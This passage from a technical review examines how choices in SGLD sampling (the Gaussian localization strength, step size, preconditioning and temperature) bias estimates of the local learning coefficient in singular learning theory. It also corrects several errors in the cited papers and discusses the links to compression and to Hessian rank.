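Replacing a ball with a Gaussian factor makes the parameter space unbounded again, because the factor is a Gaussian prior on R^d with centre w* and variance 1/γ. If γ stays fixed while n grows, the estimator therefore approaches the global λ for that prior, which can be smaller than the local coefficient at w*. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the two agree under suitable conditions on γ, and leave the conditions to future work.

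Those conditions must sometimes rule out a fixed γ. Take K = a⁴b²/2 and w* = (1, 0), where the local coefficient is 1/2. For every fixed γ, the estimate tends to 1/4 because the samples eventually concentrate near a = 0. With a million observations, exact sampling with K in place of K_n gives about 0.25 for γ = 1, 0.45 for γ = 10 and 0.50 for γ = 100. In this example, γ has to grow faster than ½ log n.

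A large γ causes the opposite problem. In a direction where the second derivative of K is h, exact sampling contributes

½ · sh/(sh + γ)

to the estimate instead of ½, so the Gaussian factor hides directions with h below about γ/s. Ties between exponents make the estimate depend on γ as well. For K = u²v² at the origin, the local coefficient is 1/2, but the estimate at a million observations is 0.43 for γ = 1 and 0.39 for γ = 10. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) reports the same slow logarithmic dependence for this loss, and warns against treating the localization radius as a purely numerical setting.

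### Unbalanced weights

The Gaussian factor treats all weights alike, so it does not respect the rescaling symmetry. At Tw*, the squared distance in the exponent becomes

c²‖u − u*‖² + ‖v − v*‖²/c²

in terms of the original incoming weights u and outgoing weights v. With the same γ, the factor therefore holds u much more tightly than before and v much more loosely.

The effect appears in a linear neuron with eleven inputs and one output, v⟨u, x⟩, where the inputs are uncorrelated with variance one and the true coefficient vector u_0 has length one. At the true parameter (cu_0, 1/c), K has second derivative 1/c² in ten directions and c² + 1/c² in another. The local coefficient is 5.5 for every c. The table gives the estimate under exact sampling, for a million observations and γ = 1, and the largest step size at which SGLD with full gradients is stable.

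| c | Estimate | Largest stable step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 4.89 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹³ |

SGLD only approximates the target density, with an error that depends on the step size ε. If k = sh + γ is the total curvature in one direction, the samples have variance 1/(k(1 − εk/4)) instead of 1/k, and the chain diverges once εk exceeds 4. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the steepest direction at c = 1 contributes about 4% too much, but the chain diverges for c above about 7.4. A smaller step restores stability but makes the chain move very slowly in the flatter directions. At c = 100, even with the largest stable step, the chain would need more than 40 million updates before its position in those ten directions no longer depended on where it started. The longest chains in the tests on linear networks had 50,000 updates. A chain that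 stops too early underestimates the coefficient.

To choose the step size, Lau and colleagues recommend computing how often an exact version of the sampler would accept the steps, and aiming for 90% to 95%. (Their printed instructions for adjusting the step are the wrong way round, since a low acceptance rate calls for a smaller step.)

### The rescaling experiment

Lau and colleagues also tested whether the estimate stays the same under rescaling, and Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, report the same experiment. They rescaled two adjacent layers of small feedforward ReLU networks by dividing the first layer's weights and biases by α and multiplying the second layer's weights by α. The estimate did not change beyond statistical error over eight orders of magnitude in α.

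The result depends on a preconditioner, a matrix A that gives each weight its own step size. Without it, the steps would have been prohibitively small. The experimenters set A by hand from the known α, but for an ordinary trained network nobody knows which α would balance the layers. Both papers say that in practice the sampler would have to learn A as it runs.

Both papers also print the formulas for the preconditioner A in reverse. For the stated rescaling, A should be 1/α² for the first layer and α² for the second. With the printed exponents, the preconditioner would make the imbalance worse, so the code presumably used the correct ones. Furman and Lau correctly include A in the noise term, but Lau and colleagues omit it.

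Even a correct A does not make the Gaussian factor invariant. In the original coordinates, the preconditioned sampler behaves as if γ were γ/α² on the first layer and γα² on the second. If α ran from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴, these values would change by a factor of up to 10⁸. The reported invariance therefore seems to require that γ was tiny or that the code also rescaled it, but the description of the experiment does not give γ's value. Replacing the squared distance with (w − w*)ᵀA⁻¹(w − w*) would make the whole procedure invariant. The experiment is encouraging early evidence that SGLD can respect the symmetry with the right preconditioner, but it does not test the isotropic sampler that most later work uses.

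### Larger models and newer samplers

Adaptive samplers have since become more common. In the linear-network tests of *From Global to Local*, the best estimates came from versions of SGLD that set step sizes as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses an adaptive sampler for reinforcement learning. These samplers probably correct for only part of a rescaling. Multiplying a weight by c divides its gradient by c. RMSProp divides each step by the typical size of the gradient, so its step-size factor is multiplied by c, but full correction requires a factor of c².

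Many studies also choose a different temperature. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, and picks the step size from a range in which the estimate hardly changes. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 60 means that the average loss of the sampled parameters is 2 above the loss at w*, a gap that may be far from the small-t limit in the definition. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, describe the inverse temperature as setting the resolution of the measurement. They prove, under assumptions on the model, that the estimates are insensitive to weak patterns in the data and so reflect a simplified data distribution.

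At the largest scale, the samples may not be local. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) found that, under its documented settings, SGLD chains had a median displacement of 4.76 times the root-mean-square size of the weights. For the final checkpoint of the full model, the average loss rose from 1.379 to 10.562, close to the 11.594 the chains reached without the loss gradient. Over a whole chain, the Gaussian factor pulled the weights back by only about 0.002%. With γ = 10⁶ and a step size of 10⁻⁷, the displacement fell to 0.078 and the loss to 1.408. Samples with a loss above 10 give little information about the geometry near w*, although differences between such estimates may still be useful for other purposes.

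### Compression

Urdshals and colleagues connect λ to data compression. A sender first transmits a probability distribution from the model and then the data, encoded with that distribution. They prove that some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length by

λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1).

The theorem assumes a compact parameter set W. Sending a distribution to within a tolerance t takes a message of length log(Vol(W)/V(t)), where V(t) is the volume of the parameters within t of it, and on R^d the total volume is infinite. One could use Gaussian probabilities instead of volumes, and λ would then be the exponent of the prior probability. But the proof also requires every parameter to give every symbol at least some fixed positive probability. A language model with unbounded last-layer weights violates this, because large weights can push probabilities arbitrarily close to zero.

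The experiments use language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher estimated coefficients were generally harder to compress. For quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This supports using the estimates to compare checkpoints of similar models, but does not confirm their absolute values. The theorem also concerns the global λ, while the estimates are local.

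### Hessian rank and ReLU networks

*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (November 2026) assumes a bounded parameter set and an analytic loss. Its main theorem is that the rank r of the loss's Hessian at a local minimum is at most twice the local learning coefficient. In suitable coordinates, the loss is a sum of r squares plus a non-negative remainder. Dropping the remainder can only enlarge the low-loss region, and with the squares alone the region's volume scales as the loss threshold to the power r/2, so the coefficient is at least r/2.

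The theorem shows a mistake in one of the paper's examples, a linear network of widths 5, 3, 2 and 1 with true function zero. The paper states a coefficient of 1/2 at a parameter where the Hessian has rank 2. The paper's general formula gives 1 there, which is consistent with the theorem.

For nonlinear networks, the paper relies on SGLD estimates of the local learning coefficient. At each of the five parameters it examines, some neurons in the last hidden layer have zero incoming weights and the rest have zero outgoing weights. With GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, the number of large Hessian eigenvalues was at most about twice the estimate. With ReLU, the results were unclear.

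Part of the difficulty is that the Hessian may not exist. If two ReLU neurons in a single hidden layer have zero incoming weights but non-zero outgoing weights, the loss is not twice differentiable at that point. Software usually sets the derivative of max(0, z) at zero to zero, so every entry for these neurons in the computed Hessian would be zero.

The sampler's settings add uncertainty. With 1,024 inputs, nβ is about 148, so γ = 1 outweighs the loss's curvature in directions where the second derivative is below about 0.007. At the paper's step size, a chain needs over 3,000 updates to become nearly independent of its starting point in such directions, but the chains had only 2,500. The unclear ReLU results are therefore weak evidence about whether the bound extends to ReLU networks.
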